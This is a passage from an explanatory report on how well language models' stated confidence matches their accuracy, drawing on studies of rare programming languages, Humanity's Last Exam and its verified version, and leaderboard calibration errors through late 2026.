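Comparing a single model's results across effort settings can be misleading, because effort also changed which questions the model answered. At the lowest setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its token limit and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. Its typical error on the rest was 6% of the true value. At the highest setting, it answered every question, with a typical error of 24%. The questions it answered at the lowest setting were probably the easy ones, so the larger error at the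 highest setting may not mean that more reasoning made it less accurate.

The researchers largely corrected the ranges afterwards with a method called conformal prediction. On 30% of the questions, they divided the error of each estimate by the width of its stated range and found the multiple of the width that would have covered the true value about 95% of the time. They then applied that multiple to the remaining questions. If the multiple is 3, an estimate of 20% with a range of 18% to 22%, which is 4 points wide, gets a new range that extends 12 points on either side, from 8% to 32%. This brought most of the models close to the intended 95%. However, the method guarantees coverage only on average across questions, so the new ranges could still be too narrow on hard questions and too wide on easy ones.

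### Rare programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) varies familiarity within one subject by testing six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models included Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o and o1, whose sizes are undisclosed. Weak models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were more overconfident, and models were also more overconfident on rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. On common languages such as Python, they tended to be better calibrated or underconfident.

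A programming language's rarity is a good measure of difficulty here because it comes from popularity rankings rather than from the models' mistakes. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between overconfidence and a language's rarity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But it also describes the 0.80 as a correlation with confidence, which would be a different result.

The study's other statistics are harder to use. The researchers also asked models which of two questions they were more confident about, converted the choices into chess-style ratings, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The question a model ranks lowest gets 0 and the one it ranks highest gets 1, however likely the model is to answer either correctly, so the gap between a rating and accuracy is not a calibration error.

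The main correlations compare accuracy with the difference between stated confidence and this rating, so they do not measure overconfidence either. The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and for the six models, which suggests a copying error. That leaves only the pattern in stated confidence, which agrees with the hard-easy effect in other studies.

### Humanity's Last Exam

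The best-known figures on very hard questions come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, reviewers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Like SimpleQA, HLE may therefore over-represent questions that models answer confidently but wrongly.

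*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, found poor calibration in every model tested. Each model gave a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. The paper reports the root-mean-square version of ECE that Matta and colleagues also used, which is never lower than ECE when the bins are the same. Typical calibration errors were above 80 points, with accuracy below 10%.

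On a test that models mostly fail, calibration error depends heavily on how confident the models are overall. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored a much lower calibration error than earlier models. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated this result for Scale in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* They replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, kept its answers the same, and recalculated the error.

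| Model | Accuracy on HLE | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 20% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 13% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

o3 did no better than random numbers, and the other three did much worse. Its stated confidence was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy showed no clear relation to it. o3 therefore had a lower error mainly because it stated lower numbers, and those numbers did not help to pick out its right answers. If it had stated 20% on every question, its error would have been close to zero.

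The published calibration errors also seem slightly too low. o4-mini's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 59 points, so its calibration error should be at least 59 points, but the reported figure is 57.

### The same models on easy questions

Han and colleagues then ran the four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and each model answered at least 96% of them correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
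| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 97% | 84% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 100% | 4 |
| o1 | 96% | 100% | 4 |

The ranking reversed between HLE and GSM8K. o3 had the lowest calibration error on HLE but by far the highest on GSM8K, because it was underconfident on questions it almost always got right. Averaged over the two tests, o3 and o4-mini had similar errors of 29 and 30 points.

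o3's low confidence was not completely indiscriminate. Between GSM8K and HLE, its accuracy fell by 76 points and its confidence by 29. o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its confidence by only 7. The newer model was more sensitive to the difference between a very easy test and a very hard one, even though its confidence did not separate right from wrong answers within the hard one.

Part of o3's underconfidence also depended on the wording of the request. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as state it, o3's average confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90% and its error fell from 24 to 9, although it never gave the explanation.

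### Newer systems on Humanity's Last Exam

The highest accuracy on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard rose from 25% in August 2025 to 55% by November 2026. The table gives some of the results Scale Labs lists. The last column shows the calibration error of an imaginary model with the same accuracy whose stated confidence is always 100%.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
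| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 8% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20% | 34 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| Most accurate system | 55% | 39 | 45 |

Calibration error has fallen since the first results, but for some systems higher accuracy explains the whole improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is 32 points lower than o1's. If both models had always been certain of their answers, the difference in their accuracy alone would have made it 38 points lower. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got a question wrong, it must usually have been close to certain of its answer.

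Other systems with similar accuracy have lower calibration error. GPT-5.4 Pro's calibration error is 38, and another system on the list has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20. Accuracy cannot explain these differences, so they must come from the systems' confidence.

A model that is right about half the time would have a calibration error of about 29 if it stated its confidence at random, or slightly less by Scale's method. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and the most accurate system all have larger errors than that. The system with an error of 20 does better, but we would need its AUROC or its accuracy at each level of confidence to know whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

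Mistakes in the test account for some of the apparent overconfidence. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions using experts and repeated attempts by several models. It confirmed 668 as originally released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong.

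A model that gives a correct answer with 90% confidence looks badly overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Suppose a model's average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 45%. If correcting the questions raises its accuracy to 53% without changing its confidence, its overconfidence falls from 35 points to 27. Mistakes in the benchmark probably lower the strongest models' scores most, because a weak model would have failed many of the corrected questions anyway. These mistakes could therefore hide some of the improvement in calibration since 2025, but they are too few to explain calibration errors of 40 or 50 points.

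Calibration figures for the newest models are scarce. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46% accuracy but gives no calibration error. A short search in December 2026 found no calibration figures in late-2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Several of these models have guessing rates on AA-Omniscience, but those also depend on how often a model declines to answer.
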